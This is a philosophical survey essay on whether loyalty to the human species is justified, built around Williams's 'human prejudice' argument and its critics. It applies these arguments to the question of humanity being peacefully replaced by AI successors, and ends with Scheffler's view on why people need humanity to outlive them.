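Singer has replied to the essay, as has the bioethicist Julian Savulescu in a chapter subtitled "What Do We Owe the Gods?". Both argue that Williams attacks only negative utilitarianism, the view that people should minimise suffering but need not promote happiness. An observer who also felt everyone's pleasures might be glad that the world exists, and Singer thinks only an extreme pessimist would expect otherwise. Grau replies that pleasures would hardly console anyone who really felt so much pain. He compares the observer with Alyosha in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who would refuse to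 create a happy world if its happiness depended on torturing one child to death.

Singer and Savulescu seem to be right about this. Grau's reply concerns what a being with human feelings could bear, but a utilitarian can use the observer as a way of adding up pleasures and pains without expecting anybody to feel them all. Williams is left with the more modest claim that no sane person could care equally about all the suffering in the world. Savulescu offers Singer as a counterexample because he tries to care equally, but Grau points out that accepting a duty to care equally is far from doing so.

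Neither claim gives a loyalist much of an argument against replacement. An observer who could not bear the present world would presumably welcome the AI successors Shiller describes, whose makers could leave out cruelty and hopeless desires. The limits of human sympathy may explain why people would feel less for artificial minds than for their own grandchildren. But people can know that their sympathy is limited and still decide to make way for others.

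### The visitors

Williams thinks the only moral question about other animals is how humans should treat them, because animals cannot argue. A man who thought the same about women would already be prejudiced, since women can argue with him. To see what humanism would amount to if outsiders could argue back, Williams imagines visitors from another planet who are intelligent, have advanced technology and live together by rules they understand.

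Some versions of the story are easy to judge. If the visitors proposed to eat humans, Williams thinks it would be crazy to debate their right to do so. He quotes the egoist philosopher Max Stirner on fighting off a tiger: "I defend against him not my right, but myself." If they came to help, in ways humans recognised as help, there would be little to resist. The case is harder if the visitors are kind but unforgettably disgusting, with faces that seem to seethe with worms, and want to live very close to humans and make the world more disgusting too.

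In the hardest version of Williams's thought experiment, the aliens are moderately good-looking, extremely benevolent and reasonable, and much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence or self-assertion by a species is destabilising and destructive, so they will painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities. Williams asks whether opponents of speciesism would want humans to join the aliens on principle, and not merely because resistance would fail.

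Williams expects people to divide into collaborators and resisters, much as a small nation might if a stronger one threatened to absorb it. In his example, Basque separatists appeal to loyalty to their people, which is an ethical concept even though "Basque" is not. Humans who resisted the aliens under the banner "Defend humanity" would likewise be appealing to loyalty to their species. Williams says the main lesson of the fantasy is that people already have this concept, and that it explains why they give special consideration to human beings. They have never needed to spell it out because no other creature on Earth can reason about its own species the way humans can.

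The collaborators can appeal to principles that humans share with the visitors, and Williams follows these principles to their end:

1. Shared principles might not tell two very different species how to live together. The best arrangement might then be a non-aggression pact, with each side keeping its distance and its peculiarities.
2. If the two species do have to live together, shared principles might not protect human prejudices. The visitors may know from long experience that tolerating these leads to instability and injustice, and the collaborators should then agree to give them up.
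3. The visitors might decide that human prejudices are beyond reform, and that this part of the universe will never improve until they have removed the humans. Collaborators might accept even this. If they hesitated, they could not be sure that their reluctance was anything more than another self-serving prejudice.

Williams thinks that anyone who has followed the argument this far has a single question to answer: "Which side are you on?"

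The question is meant for people who think they have outgrown species loyalty. If someone grants that the visitors are wise, fair and right about the consequences but still refuses to go along with them, Williams thinks that person is relying on something like loyalty to humanity, whatever theory they profess. But the question cannot persuade someone who would go along. Grau sees this as a general problem, because one philosopher may accept a conclusion that another thinks absurd enough to refute a theory.

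Williams also sees the danger in such loyalty. He says that people may rightly be sceptical of the coercive rhetoric, lies and violence that often accompany movements for group identity, and that opponents of speciesism quite often have a point about particular ways of treating animals. He adds that critically minded people tend to oppose group loyalty in dominant groups but accept it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. The visitors would make humanity a subordinate group, where loyalty looks most sympathetic. A generation deciding whether to build artificial minds would hold all the power, so the comparison with the Basques would support its loyalty less. The comparison would become more apt if the successors later outnumbered humans and wanted to change how humans lived.

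### Is being human an arbitrary reason?

Savulescu mainly objects that species is arbitrary. He says that being human is merely being able to interbreed with other humans or having a certain chromosomal structure, and that such facts cannot in themselves make anyone matter more, though he thinks consciousness and rationality can. Grau replies that Savulescu is using the wrong concept of a human being. People distinguished human beings from other creatures long before anyone knew about chromosomes, and the everyday concept they still use has moral attitudes built into it. Grau draws on philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein, such as Raimond Gaita, who holds that the ordinary idea of humankind grows out of people's responses to one another and depends little on the scientific criterion.

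This answers the charge as Savulescu states it, but people have built moral attitudes into many bad concepts. The everyday idea of a human being has to get its moral weight from something that those attitudes respond to, perhaps the kind of life that humans share. Grau does not say how much weight the idea deserves, and he allows that a non-human animal could sometimes have a moral status equal to or higher than a human's.

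Savulescu also rejects the contrast between humanists and racists. He argues that racists only happen to have made up theories about intelligence. They could have said "he's black" and left it there, and humanists could have made up theories of their own. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes have worked, not claiming that they had to work that way. Grau is right about what Williams claimed, but Savulescu's point still weakens the contrast. A racist who offered no theories would be no better than one who did, so humanists' lack of theories does little to defend them.

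Savulescu and Williams disagree more deeply about what reasons are. Savulescu thinks some things give people reasons whether or not anyone cares about them. On his view, the badness of pain is a reason to relieve it. Williams held that people have a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from motivations they already have could lead them to do it. Savulescu objects that, on this view, parents who did not care about their children would have no reason to care. Grau thinks this is unfair, because Williams counted loyalties, projects and patterns of emotion among a person's motivations and gave imagination a large part in deliberation. An indifferent parent might well be able to reason their way to caring.

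Grau adds that winning this dispute would not be enough for Savulescu to settle the matter. If some reasons exist independently of what people care about, one of them could be a reason for humans to care about humanity. Savulescu would need to show that there is no such reason, and Grau finds no argument in the chapter that shows this.

The burning building has come under closer examination too. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, change the story so that the people inside are permanently unconscious, and think that the call to mobilise every resource then loses most of its appeal. They go on to imagine a fire with time to save only one victim:

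- If the choice is between a permanently unconscious human and a benevolent extraterrestrial with all the capacities of a person, they think the rescuer must save the extraterrestrial.
- If the choice is between a conscious human and the same extraterrestrial, they think the rescuer may plausibly save the human.

They conclude that Williams's example mostly shows concern for persons, and that only the choice between the conscious human and the extraterrestrial leaves room for loyalty to humanity. They trace that loyalty to the biological and cultural history through which humans, and only humans, developed their distinctive capacities together. The loyalty they allow is weak and applies only once people have met their stricter duties to all persons, whatever their species.

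Grau gives examples on the other side. The philosopher Cora Diamond has pointed out that humans do not eat their dead, although the dead have no capacities. Another philosopher, Elizabeth Anderson, notes that a human child has a right to learn language, while a chimpanzee does not, even if it is capable of learning one. These examples are good evidence that being human makes some moral difference to people, but much weaker evidence that it could outweigh a large gain in well-being, as a loyalist needs it to do to answer Shiller.

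McMahan wrote his doctoral thesis under Williams and had long assumed that his supervisor must have good arguments against vegetarians. In *Bernard Williams*, McMahan describes reading the lecture as "a profound disappointment". He argues that a special tie can strengthen a person's reason to help someone, but that the lack of one does not make killing or tormenting a stranger much less wrong. He also thinks shared species is one of the weakest ties, close to shared race and far from the tie between parent and child.

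McMahan drew his distinction between helping and harming with animals in mind, but it also applies to replacement. Humans who go on having children and never build successors do not harm any successor, because none exists. So even McMahan's restricted loyalty could favour a human future, although it might be too weak to outweigh the good lives that the successors would have had. Once successors exist, the same restriction means that loyalty to humanity could not justify destroying or tormenting them.

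### The side that does what is right

Singer compares species loyalty to the tribal instinct behind "my tribe, right or wrong", and says the right and courageous answer to Williams's question is "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thinks it far-fetched that a fair-minded and far-sighted judge would ever conclude that humanity had to be removed. But if such a judge found that this was the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, Singer would side with the judge.

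Savulescu thinks that humans could be justified in resisting the visitors, but only out of self-interest. He suggests that morality might require a man to die for his country even when he has most reason to desert, and that humans facing removal might be in the same position. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams wanted to know whether a universal morality could itself justify resistance. Savulescu also admits that people might have reason to create "vastly superior lives, rather than continue the human line", which is close to Shiller's conclusion.

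Singer's answer is consistent, but it assumes that people can work out what is right before they decide whether being human counts for anything, which Williams disputes. A weakness of Williams's question is that any group, including one whose cause is terrible, can put it to a member with doubts. The thought experiment also stipulates that the visitors are wise, whereas real humans would have every reason to check the calculations of anyone who recommended their removal. Grau suspects that the two camps differ in their basic sensibilities, with one much readier than the other to let a moral theory overturn ordinary attitudes, and he doubts that argument will ever fully reconcile them.

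Grau also thinks critics have misread the essay, and Diamond agrees, naming Singer and McMahan. McMahan, for instance, treats it as a defence of eating meat, but Williams says in it that concern for animals is itself a human disposition that people have reason to extend. On this reading, Williams is defending people's right to keep a concept they already use, not proposing a rival theory in which species determines how much each being matters. Patrone (2013) answers Savulescu on Williams's behalf in *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'*, and makes the similarly modest claim that there is nothing obviously wrong with being a speciesist.

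### Removing humanity and outliving it

The visitors differ from peaceful successors in several ways that affect how far Williams's argument carries over.

| | Williams's visitors | Peaceful replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the newcomers | Another planet | Humans build them |
| Who decides that humanity should end | The visitors, perhaps with human collaborators | The last generations of humans |
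| Reason for ending it | Humans cause instability and injustice and cannot reform | Successors would live better lives on the same resources |
| What happens to living people | The visitors remove them | They live out their lives |
| What resistance would involve | Fighting the visitors | Having children, or refusing to build successors |

Williams leaves it unclear how the visitors would remove humanity, but he introduces the idea by comparing it with the film *Independence Day*, in which aliens set out to destroy everyone. People can be horrified by that without any loyalty to their species. They may object to killing, or simply want to live, as Savulescu suggests. In the peaceful scenario, humanity chooses to have no more children and nobody is killed, so a person who still objects is probably moved by something closer to pure species loyalty. But the objection may not be as strong, because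 many readers who would fight the visitors might feel only sadness, or nothing much, about humanity ending this way.

The case of the managerial visitors, who leave people alive but take away some of their customs, resembles a stage of replacement that Shiller covers only briefly. In his scenario, artificial minds would live alongside humans for generations before the last human died. If those minds were wiser and more numerous, human customs might give way to theirs long before humanity ended, and a resister could object to that without waiting for extinction.

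The sides are also less clear. Before anyone builds successors, there is no other species to stand up to, so the dispute would be among humans, with Shiller in the position of Williams's collaborators. Loyalty to the species could still guide people in that dispute, for example by giving them a reason to raise human children. But Williams's collaborators rely on principles that they share with strangers, whereas parents who had brought up an artificial mind could also appeal to their love for it.

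Williams's argument supports a claim about what humans may care about and resist. He cannot use it to show that replacement would be a worse outcome from every point of view, because he denies that things can be better or worse apart from anyone's point of view. The same denial counts against Shiller, if Shiller means that a world of happier minds would be better in that absolute sense. The loyalty Williams defends is also agent-relative, so the visitors and the successors would have as much right to be loyal to their own kind as humans have.

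A fair-minded successor might therefore understand why humans had resisted and still be glad that they failed. Williams would have to take that attitude seriously, because besides the human point of view and the imaginary cosmic one, he allows for the point of view of other creatures whom humans could respect. Humans could probably respect flourishing successors.

### The silicon half of humanity

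Savulescu imagines that half the human population turns out to be silicon-based instead of carbon-based. He expects that the discovery would not bother people much, and infers that species membership cannot be what they care about. Grau accepts the prediction but rejects the inference. He argues that people would still think of their silicon neighbours as human, because the neighbours would still fall under the everyday concept. Sophie Grace Chappell, a philosopher whose work Grau draws on, prefers to say that people would have found more than one species of moral person. Grau thinks little depends on which description is better.

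Whether replacement would end humanity depends largely on whether the silicon half are human. If they are, artificial successors might be human too, in which case humanity would continue even if only the successors remained. If the silicon half are persons of another species, the successors would be too, and humanity would end with the last carbon-based human.

Grau's reply supports the wider use of "human" only for beings like those in Savulescu's story. The silicon people have lived undetected among everyone else, so they presumably have similar homes, friendships and faces. Successors with humanlike bodies who grew up in human households might come close to them, but a million copies of one mind in a data centre would not. People in the story also learn that their neighbours are silicon only after coming to regard them as human, whereas everyone would know from the start that successors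 were artificial. People who would still call an old friend human might not apply the word to a new kind of being.

The shared history that Pugh and colleagues describe supports a similar conclusion. The silicon people could claim a part in that history if their ancestors had lived alongside carbon-based humans for long enough. AI successors would inherit its results without having helped to make most of it, though they would share more history with humans the longer the two lived together.

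*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status, so some possible AIs would deserve moral consideration similar to that of humans. A loyalist can accept that AI successors might have full moral status and still mourn the end of humanity. But she will find it harder to answer the charge of arbitrariness with the everyday concept of a human being and then switch to a biological concept to exclude every artificial mind. If being human means sharing a certain kind of life, successors who shared enough of it would be human, and she would have no reason to call it a catastrophe if they outlived the rest. If being human depends on chromosomes, replacement will always end humanity, but she still has to answer Savulescu's question of why chromosomes should matter.

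## Whether loyalty to a species is like loyalty to a family, a nation or a race

People admire a mother who puts her own child's schooling ahead of a stranger's. They mostly tolerate a citizen who would rather help her own country's poor than another's, and they condemn an employer who hires only white applicants. All three favour people because of some tie to them, so a tie alone can't make favouritism respectable. Someone who wants the future to belong to humans has to explain which of the three she resembles.

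The question is harder to answer because the same loyalty can look generous or narrow depending on the alternative. The Confucian scholar Tu Weiming, whose work Axtell discusses in *Partiality Traps and our Need for Risk-Aware Ethics and Epistemology*, pictures moral growth as a series of widening circles, in any of which a person may get stuck. Caring for one's family is a step beyond egoism, but someone who goes no further is guilty of nepotism, and people who stop at wider circles can fall into ethnocentrism or chauvinistic nationalism. Tu hopes people will arrive at a community that includes all of humanity. Loyalty to humanity looks like the last stage when compared with nationalism, but it might be one more place to get stuck in a world that could also contain billions of artificial minds. Axtell, who has animals and the environment in mind, leaves open whether favouring humans is a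 trap.

### Three accounts of why people may favour their own

The philosopher Simon Keller, in *Partiality* (2013), compares three explanations of why people may give special treatment to family and friends. On the projects view, the reasons come from the place these people have in one's life and commitments. On the relationships view, they come from the relationship itself. On the individuals view, which Keller defends, they come from the worth of the person one favours.

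A campaigner against nuclear weapons may have spent her working life trying to protect humanity's future, and on the projects view she is entitled to give that future extra weight. But a white supremacist may be just as committed to the future of the white race, so a defender of this view also has to say which commitments are worth having. And an engineer who has devoted her life to artificial minds would have the same kind of reason to favour the successors.

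The relationships view fits families and friends well. John Cottingham argues that partiality is part of love, so a man who gave his friend's needs no extra weight would not be much of a friend. Most humans have no such relationship with one another, and they could live together well without favouring humans over other minds. Jeske, who defends the relationships view, thinks that people's intimate relationships with animals add great value to their lives. If people can have intimate relationships with dogs, they can presumably have them with artificial minds too.

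Keller rejects both views because he thinks neither captures what it is like to act well towards someone close. A father sitting up with a sick daughter is thinking about her, and probably not about his commitments or the value of fatherhood. Metapsychology's review of *Partiality* criticizes Keller for falling back on this appeal to experience against every objection. On his own individuals view, other children are worth as much as the daughter, but the father's relationship with her allows her worth to give him special reasons. The successors may be worth as much as humans, so a loyalist who accepts this view still has to show that sharing a species can also allow the worth of humans to give us special reasons.

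### A history of doing good together

Kolodny (2010), in *Which Relationships Justify Partiality?*, argues roughly that a relationship justifies favouritism if each of the encounters that make it up would call for a similar response on its own. Someone whom a stranger has helped once owes the stranger some gratitude, so it makes sense that years of helping each other should call for lasting concern. Two people who merely share a skin colour or a species have not had any encounter that calls for a response.

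Hurka's account in *The justification of national partiality* suits larger groups better. He thinks people may be partial to those with whom they have done good or suffered harm. Most citizens of a large country never meet, so their shared history is less intimate than a married couple's, but they may have achieved a great deal together, for example by building a health service or defending a democracy.

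If loyalty rests on a history of doing good together, humanity seems to qualify for it at least as well as most nations. People on every continent took part in the campaign that wiped out smallpox, and farmers, sailors and scholars who never met built up most of human knowledge. But humans have also enslaved and massacred one another, and Hurka doesn't think doing evil together is a reason for solidarity. A slave and a slave owner share a history without having done any good together.

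Even a good shared history may not support loyalty to a *species*. François Jaquet's *Indirect Defenses of Speciesism Make No Sense* defends the principle that a feature can only justify discriminating on the basis of that feature. By that principle, a history of doing good together could justify favouring only those who took part in it. Artificial minds that had worked beside humans for two centuries would have had a much larger part in it than a people who had lived apart from everyone else for thousands of years.

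Loyalty to a nation also applies in fewer situations than loyalty to a family. A parent may put their own child first in a famine, a fire or a queue for medicine. Many people who think a state may put its own citizens first in war would not think a bystander may let a foreigner drown to save a compatriot. *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* argues that these views are consistent, because partiality to a nation applies only in certain settings. Loyalty to humanity could work in the same way. Someone might think that a rescuer should toss a coin to decide whether to save a human or an artificial mind, and still think that humans may keep the Earth for their own descendants.

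### Nozick's principle and McMahan's Martians

In a 1983 review of a book on animal rights by the philosopher Tom Regan, Robert Nozick suggested that loyalty to a species might need no further basis, such as a shared history. He wondered whether simply being human might command special respect only from other humans. This would follow from a general principle that "members of any species may legitimately give their fellows more weight" than a neutral observer would. Nozick gave little argument for the principle, but it doesn't imply that humans are superior, and it equally permits AI successors to favour their own kind.

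In *Our Fellow Creatures*, McMahan (2005) ranks shared species close to shared race. He argues that sharing a species isn't a personal relationship like that between parent and child. It also doesn't consist of shared values, as sharing a culture does, because some humans have such severe cognitive impairments that they share other people's values no more than animals do. That leaves genealogy, genetics or the capacity to interbreed, which are much like what members of a race have in common.

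The point about impairment matters less here than in the debate McMahan was writing for, which is about whether impaired humans have a higher status than animals with similar abilities. Someone who mourns the end of humanity is usually thinking of people with languages, jokes and family quarrels, and she could say that a way of life unites nearly all humans. This tie would be richer than the one McMahan dismisses, but it would be harder to exclude the AI successors from it.

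The tie that people feel may not depend on genetics. Jaquet (2025), in *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really*, discusses a case in which human parents have a daughter, Anomaly, who looks like any other baby but whose mutated DNA makes her a member of a new species on any genetic definition. Travis Timmerman, who devised the case, thinks it would lead people who favour humans to give up their view. Jaquet expects them to insist that Anomaly is human and drop the genetic definition instead. That would fit Grau's point that the everyday idea of a human being has little to do with chromosomes.

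McMahan also imagines Martians who are moral agents. If the reason to favour humans is agent-relative, Martians don't share it, though they might owe some consideration to people who care about their fellow humans, much as they would to people who care about their pets. On that view, if the Martians watched humanity die out peacefully, they would have reason to regret it only for the sake of any humans who had minded.

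A loyalist might instead argue that species loyalty is useful because it might move people to look after the most vulnerable humans, much as patriotism moves citizens to make sacrifices for one another. McMahan replies that species loyalty has also led people to ignore the interests of a far larger number of animals. In *The ethics of killing*, he compares this with nationalism, in which people often achieve solidarity by contrasting an idealised picture of themselves with outsiders. Artificial minds living beside humans would be obvious targets for this kind of contempt, although the problem would not arise for a generation that never built any.

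Kumar replies in *Permissible Killing and the Irrelevance of Being Human* that there are more plausible accounts of why species matters than McMahan allows. But Kumar is writing about whom it is permissible to kill, and peaceful replacement involves no killing.

### The comparison with racism

The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, according to Hopster's *Science and Speciesism* (2022). Ryder argued that "race" and "species" are both vague terms that people apply largely by physical appearance, and that racism and speciesism are illogical in the same way. Singer adopted the word in *Animal Liberation* (1975), where he argued that racism is wrong because it violates the principle that like interests deserve equal consideration, and that speciesism violates the same principle.

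The philosopher Carl Cohen objected to comparing species with races, because species differ in morally important ways and races do not. Hopster answers that Singer never denied that species differ, since his principle covers only interests that are alike. Cohen's objection wouldn't help someone loyal to humanity anyway, because the successors have the abilities that he thought set humans above animals, and may have more of them.

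Shelly Kagan doubts that speciesism has to be a prejudice. As Samuel Director explains in *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement*, Kagan thinks people are prejudiced if they hold a view on evidence that they would reject for other claims of the same sort. Racists typically rely on claims about intelligence or character that fail their own usual standards, as Williams also noticed. But someone who finds it evident that humans count for more is not prejudiced in this sense if she also trusts her moral intuitions on other subjects.

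In *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, which the research group GREEA summarises, Jaquet reads Kagan as posing a dilemma for Singer's principle of equal consideration. If the principle requires people to weigh like interests equally whatever else is true, it has counterexamples, such as a murderer's wish for a pleasant evening, which perhaps counts for less than other people's. If it requires this only when there is no relevant difference, Singer must first show that species is not a relevant difference.

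Many philosophers found Kagan's defence unsatisfactory, and it seems to imply that a racist who relies only on intuition is not prejudiced. Director therefore offers a different defence, which takes prejudice to involve irrationality, disregard of evidence and bad intentions. He lists more than twenty philosophers, including Williams and Grau, who have defended speciesism or views that entail it, and argues that at least some are as able, well informed and sincere as their opponents. An opponent who accepts this cannot consistently call them prejudiced.

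Director says he is not arguing that speciesism is true, so at most he has cleared some of its defenders of prejudice. His argument also has a weakness that matters for replacement. Everyone in the dispute belongs to the favoured group, and nobody can yet ask the successors what they think. If a panel of men split evenly over whether women should vote, that would be poor evidence that the opponents were unprejudiced.

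Kagan and Director both focus on how people come to hold a belief, but racism often involves no belief about anyone's moral status. Jaquet's example is Buck, a white man who favours white people because he disrespects black people, and who has never given much thought to the moral status of either. Buck is plainly a racist, so a person's loyalty to humanity could also be objectionable even if she had never defended it with a bad argument. But much of what is wrong with Buck is his disrespect, and people can favour humans without disrespecting artificial minds, just as parents favour their own children without despising the neighbours'.

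A comparison with racial loyalty that involves no disrespect is more troubling for the loyalist. A white man might wish nobody ill but be distressed that, after a few centuries of happy intermarriage, there will be no white people. As in the peaceful replacement of humanity, nobody is coerced and everyone in that future is doing well. Most people would think his distress racist or at best foolish, because nothing valuable depends on skin colour. The loyalist must say that something valuable does depend on being human. If she names a quality such as kindness, Shiller will ask why a successor could not have it. She has a stronger reply if she names a way of life, with its childhoods, old age and shared meals, because a species shapes how its members live in a way that skin colour does not. Her regret would then be closer to regret for a vanished culture than to the white man's distress.

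### Tribal psychology and the love of children

Someone who simply finds it evident that humans matter more faces another objection from Jaquet. In his example, Pam comes home from a night out and sees a kangaroo at her kitchen table. Then she remembers eating mushrooms that cause hallucinations of marsupials. The memory takes away her reason for believing that the kangaroo is there, though it doesn't prove that there isn't one. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, which combines a claim about what caused a belief with a claim that such causes are a poor guide to the truth.

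In *Speciesism and Tribalism*, Jaquet argues that the belief that humans matter more comes largely from tribalism, an evolved tendency to favour members of one's own group over outsiders. This tendency is easily triggered. In a 1973 experiment, Michael Billig and Henri Tajfel divided participants into two groups, telling them the division was random, and had them allocate money to one another. Participants would rather give less to their own group than see the other group get more. Some evidence suggests that people also treat animals as outsiders. British participants in a study by Tendayi Viki and colleagues matched animal words with French names more often than with English ones. People who accept speciesist claims are also more likely to accept racist and sexist ones.

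Jaquet gives two reasons to distrust a moral belief that comes from tribalism. Tribalism evolved because it helped people to cooperate with strangers in groups of a few thousand, and it would have done so whether or not the beliefs it produced were true. It also leads people to racist beliefs. Once the intuition that humans matter more is set aside, other intuitions remain, such as the one that people should not treat peaceful and intelligent aliens as they treat animals. Jaquet concludes that speciesism is wrong.

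His evidence is about animals, and tribal feeling might lead people either to welcome artificial minds or to reject them. People tell insiders from outsiders by language, clothing and appearance, and they feel more for animals that resemble humans. So they might warm to successors with friendly faces and reject equally happy ones that lived in a data centre. If so, tribal psychology would be a reason to doubt both their readiness to welcome successors and their reluctance to do so.

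The argument may also prove too much, because parents' conviction that they should put their own children first evolved too. Jaquet answers in a footnote that this conviction comes from kin altruism, the tendency to help relatives, whereas tribalism serves large groups of people who don't know one another. But he adds that kin altruism also evolved, so beliefs about special duties to one's family may be unjustified too.

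Many parents will find the second answer harder to believe than any theory of how evolution affects moral judgement. They could reasonably conclude that an evolutionary origin is not enough to discredit a belief. Jaquet's point about tribalism's record would still hold. It counts against loyalty to a species more than against love of one's children, though family feeling has led to plenty of nepotism and feuding.

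A loyalist could borrow an analogy from Michael Huemer that Jaquet himself uses to defend moral reasoning in general. Our ancestors gained nothing by seeing stars, but eyes useful for seeing things on Earth can see stars too. Perhaps a capacity for attachment that evolved in families and tribes can also pick out larger things that deserve attachment. But the same capacity attaches people to bad causes, so the loyalist would need some independent reason to think that humanity deserves it.

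Also, a debunking argument only works against beliefs. Learning that she took hallucinogenic mushrooms removes Pam's reason to believe that there is a kangaroo in her kitchen, but it doesn't show that she is wrong to want one there. Jaquet's argument therefore doesn't affect a person who merely wants humanity to continue. It could apply to her only if she also claims that everyone ought to want this, or that the successors' future would be worse.

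### People who do not exist yet

A mother who pays for her child's schooling is helping a child who already exists. In the peaceful scenario, everyone alive is well looked after, and the humans who miss out have not been conceived. Like the artificial minds that would take their place, they are only possible beings, and nobody has a relationship with them.

Even prospective parents face this problem, as Douglas (2019) shows in *Parental Partiality and Future Children*. He describes a couple who win £10,000 and save it to educate a child they have not yet conceived, instead of giving it to a charity that educates poor children in Africa. This is acceptable by common sense, but the couple have made no agreement with the child, have not begun to create it and, Douglas argues, cannot yet love it, because love is an attachment to a particular individual. In another of his cases, a phone call makes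 a man fifteen minutes late to give a sperm sample at a fertility clinic, so a different sperm fertilises his partner's egg. The couple will have a different child as a result, but Douglas doubts that they would feel any loss.

The couple do share genes with their future child, who will belong to their extended family. Douglas notes that people also appeal to genes and group membership to justify partiality towards their own race, nation or species. He thinks it implausible that such reasons are as strong as those parents have to favour the children they are raising. So if the loyalist's case for possible humans relies on shared genes, it relies on the weakest of parents' reasons for partiality.

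Cheong (2025), in *Proactivity, Partiality, and Procreation*, defends the couple by deriving their present reasons from the ones they will have later. People who are going to owe a child an education, for example, can start saving for it now. But this doesn't tell the last generation of humans whether to have human children or to bring up artificial minds, because they will become attached to whichever they raise and will then have a parent's reasons to favour them. Podgorski (2020), in *Partiality, Identity, and Procreation*, examines decisions of this kind, in which what people do determines who their children will be. If a couple will love whichever child they have, they can't choose between two possible children by asking which one they will love.

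A better answer draws on the philosopher Hallvard Lillehammer's distinction between concern for identifiable individuals and concern for a group to which someone has a special attachment, such as a family. A woman can want her family to flourish a century from now without having any particular descendant in mind. A loyalist could likewise deny that possible humans have a better claim to be born than possible AI minds. She wants there to be more humans because she is attached to humanity, which already exists and cannot continue without them.

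### Grandchildren and languages

A man who hopes for grandchildren, like someone loyal to humanity's future members, has no particular individuals in mind, and nobody thinks him prejudiced. Part of what he wants is to know and love his grandchildren, which he could do if his daughter adopted a child, and perhaps if she raised an artificial mind. If he would be equally happy with a biological, adopted or artificial grandchild, his hope doesn't support loyalty to the species. If he insists on biological descendants, his hope does resemble the loyalist's, but many people would think less of him for it. He also expects to meet his grandchildren, whereas most of the humans a loyalist wants to exist would live long after her death.

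A closer comparison is the wish for a language to survive. A Welsh speaker may want people to be speaking Welsh in 2300, although she will never meet them and doesn't care who they are. She loves the language, its poetry and the conversations she has had in it, and it can survive only if people speak it. She doesn't think possible Welsh speakers deserve to exist more than possible English speakers do. Her wish would begin to look like racial loyalty only if she cared whether the speakers were of Welsh descent.

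If loyalty to humanity is like this, it can be respectable even if the loyalist has no relationship to possible people. But a child of immigrants who learns Welsh keeps the language alive as well as anyone, and successors might likewise keep much of humanity's way of life going. To exclude them, the loyalist would have to show that they could carry it on only superficially, as a recording preserves the sound of a language that nobody speaks anymore.

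Loyalty to humanity also differs from loyalty to a language in whom it can harm. Few Welsh speakers would want their grandchildren to speak only Welsh if this condemned them to poverty, because those same grandchildren could have been better off speaking English. Human children could not have been born as artificial minds, and not building successors harms nobody, so someone loyal to humanity can act on that loyalty without making anyone's life worse. On Shiller's principle, she would still be wrong to pass up so much well-being.

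## Scheffler on why we need humanity to outlive us

In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) argues that if people stopped expecting others to go on living after them, much of what they now care about would matter less to them, or not at all. On this view, people depend on humanity's future much more heavily than a Welsh speaker depends on the future of Welsh. If she learned that her language would die out soon after her, she would be sad, but she could probably still enjoy her work and her garden. If Scheffler is right, a loyalist would have a new kind of reason to dread replacement, because the worth of her own life might depend on there being humans after her death.

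Scheffler delivered *The Afterlife* as the Tanner Lectures at Berkeley. The lectures became the core of his book *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), which adds a third lecture and commentaries by the philosophers Susan Wolf, Harry Frankfurt, Seana Shiffrin and Niko Kolodny. Scheffler uses "collective afterlife" to mean the survival of other human beings after one's own death. He doesn't believe in life after death for the individual.

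### The asteroid and the world without births

Suppose you learn that you will live a normal lifespan, but that a giant asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after your death. Scheffler calls this the doomsday scenario, and he expects that most people would be dismayed by it. He thinks few would shrug it off on the grounds that they would already be dead, which suggests that people care about more than their own experiences. He also expects that few would weigh the good consequences, such as the end of all torture and genocide, against the bad ones, such as the end of all love and creativity.

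Much of that dismay would be about the friends and children whom the asteroid would kill, so Scheffler turns to a case in which nobody dies early. In P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), no woman has given birth for more than twenty-five years. Everyone can live out a natural life, and humanity will end when the last of them dies. Suicides increase, and a lethargy sets in that the French call *ennui universel*. The British government opens pornography shops to keep up interest in sex, and people lavish attention on dolls and pets. In Scheffler's infertility scenario, humanity ends peacefully, without successors and without anyone having chosen it.

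Scheffler doubts that people in this world would merely be afraid of growing old with nobody to look after them. He supposes that well-programmed robots will care for the last generation, and finds it incredible that people would then face the end of humanity as calmly as they now face their own deaths.

Scheffler's afterlife conjecture is that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to engage in them and become emotionally detached from them. He exempts relief from severe pain, and probably friendship. He also more or less exempts games, because their goals, such as putting a hotel on a Monopoly square, were already pointless. He finds the conjecture plausible and stipulates that it is true. Frankfurt objects that it is an empirical claim resting on thought experiments, and that data might show it to be false.

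People's despair could also be mistaken. Scheffler imagines an all-powerful being who offers either to restore humanity's future or to give everyone a drug that makes them falsely believe in it. Hardly anyone would think the two offers equally good. He infers that people implicitly believe their activities would be worth less without a human future, not just that they would feel worth less. He thinks this belief would be right about cancer research, but he is less sure about a historian's planned study of Bulgarian military history.

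### Cancer research, traditions and a party left early

Scheffler uses cancer research as his main example because its success may be a long way off and most of the people who would benefit are not yet alive. A researcher who knows this is still happy to work towards a cure that she may never see. If the earth were about to be destroyed, she would have much less reason to continue. Scheffler agrees that she would then be giving up an unachievable goal, but points out that the prospect of her own death does not make the goal seem unachievable or pointless to her, whereas the prospect of everybody else's does. The same is true of making buildings safer in earthquakes, reforming institutions and protecting the environment. He suspects that it is also true of some art and scholarship, which people produce with an audience in mind.

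People also want the things they value to last. Scheffler holds that valuing something involves believing that it is valuable, being emotionally vulnerable to how it fares, and seeing reasons to act on its behalf. He therefore sees something close to a conceptual link between valuing a thing and wanting to preserve it. G. A. Cohen used a similar idea in a separate defence of existing things.

People can't look after what they value once they die, and traditions are a partial remedy. Scheffler describes them as practices people maintain to preserve what they value beyond a single lifetime. Altshuler (2020), in *The Significance of Future Generations*, gives rabbinical study, stamp collecting and Cajun cooking as examples. He thinks even people who take up a hobby to pass the time tend to start caring whether others will carry it on. Someone who joins a tradition can see herself as its custodian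 until the next generation takes over.

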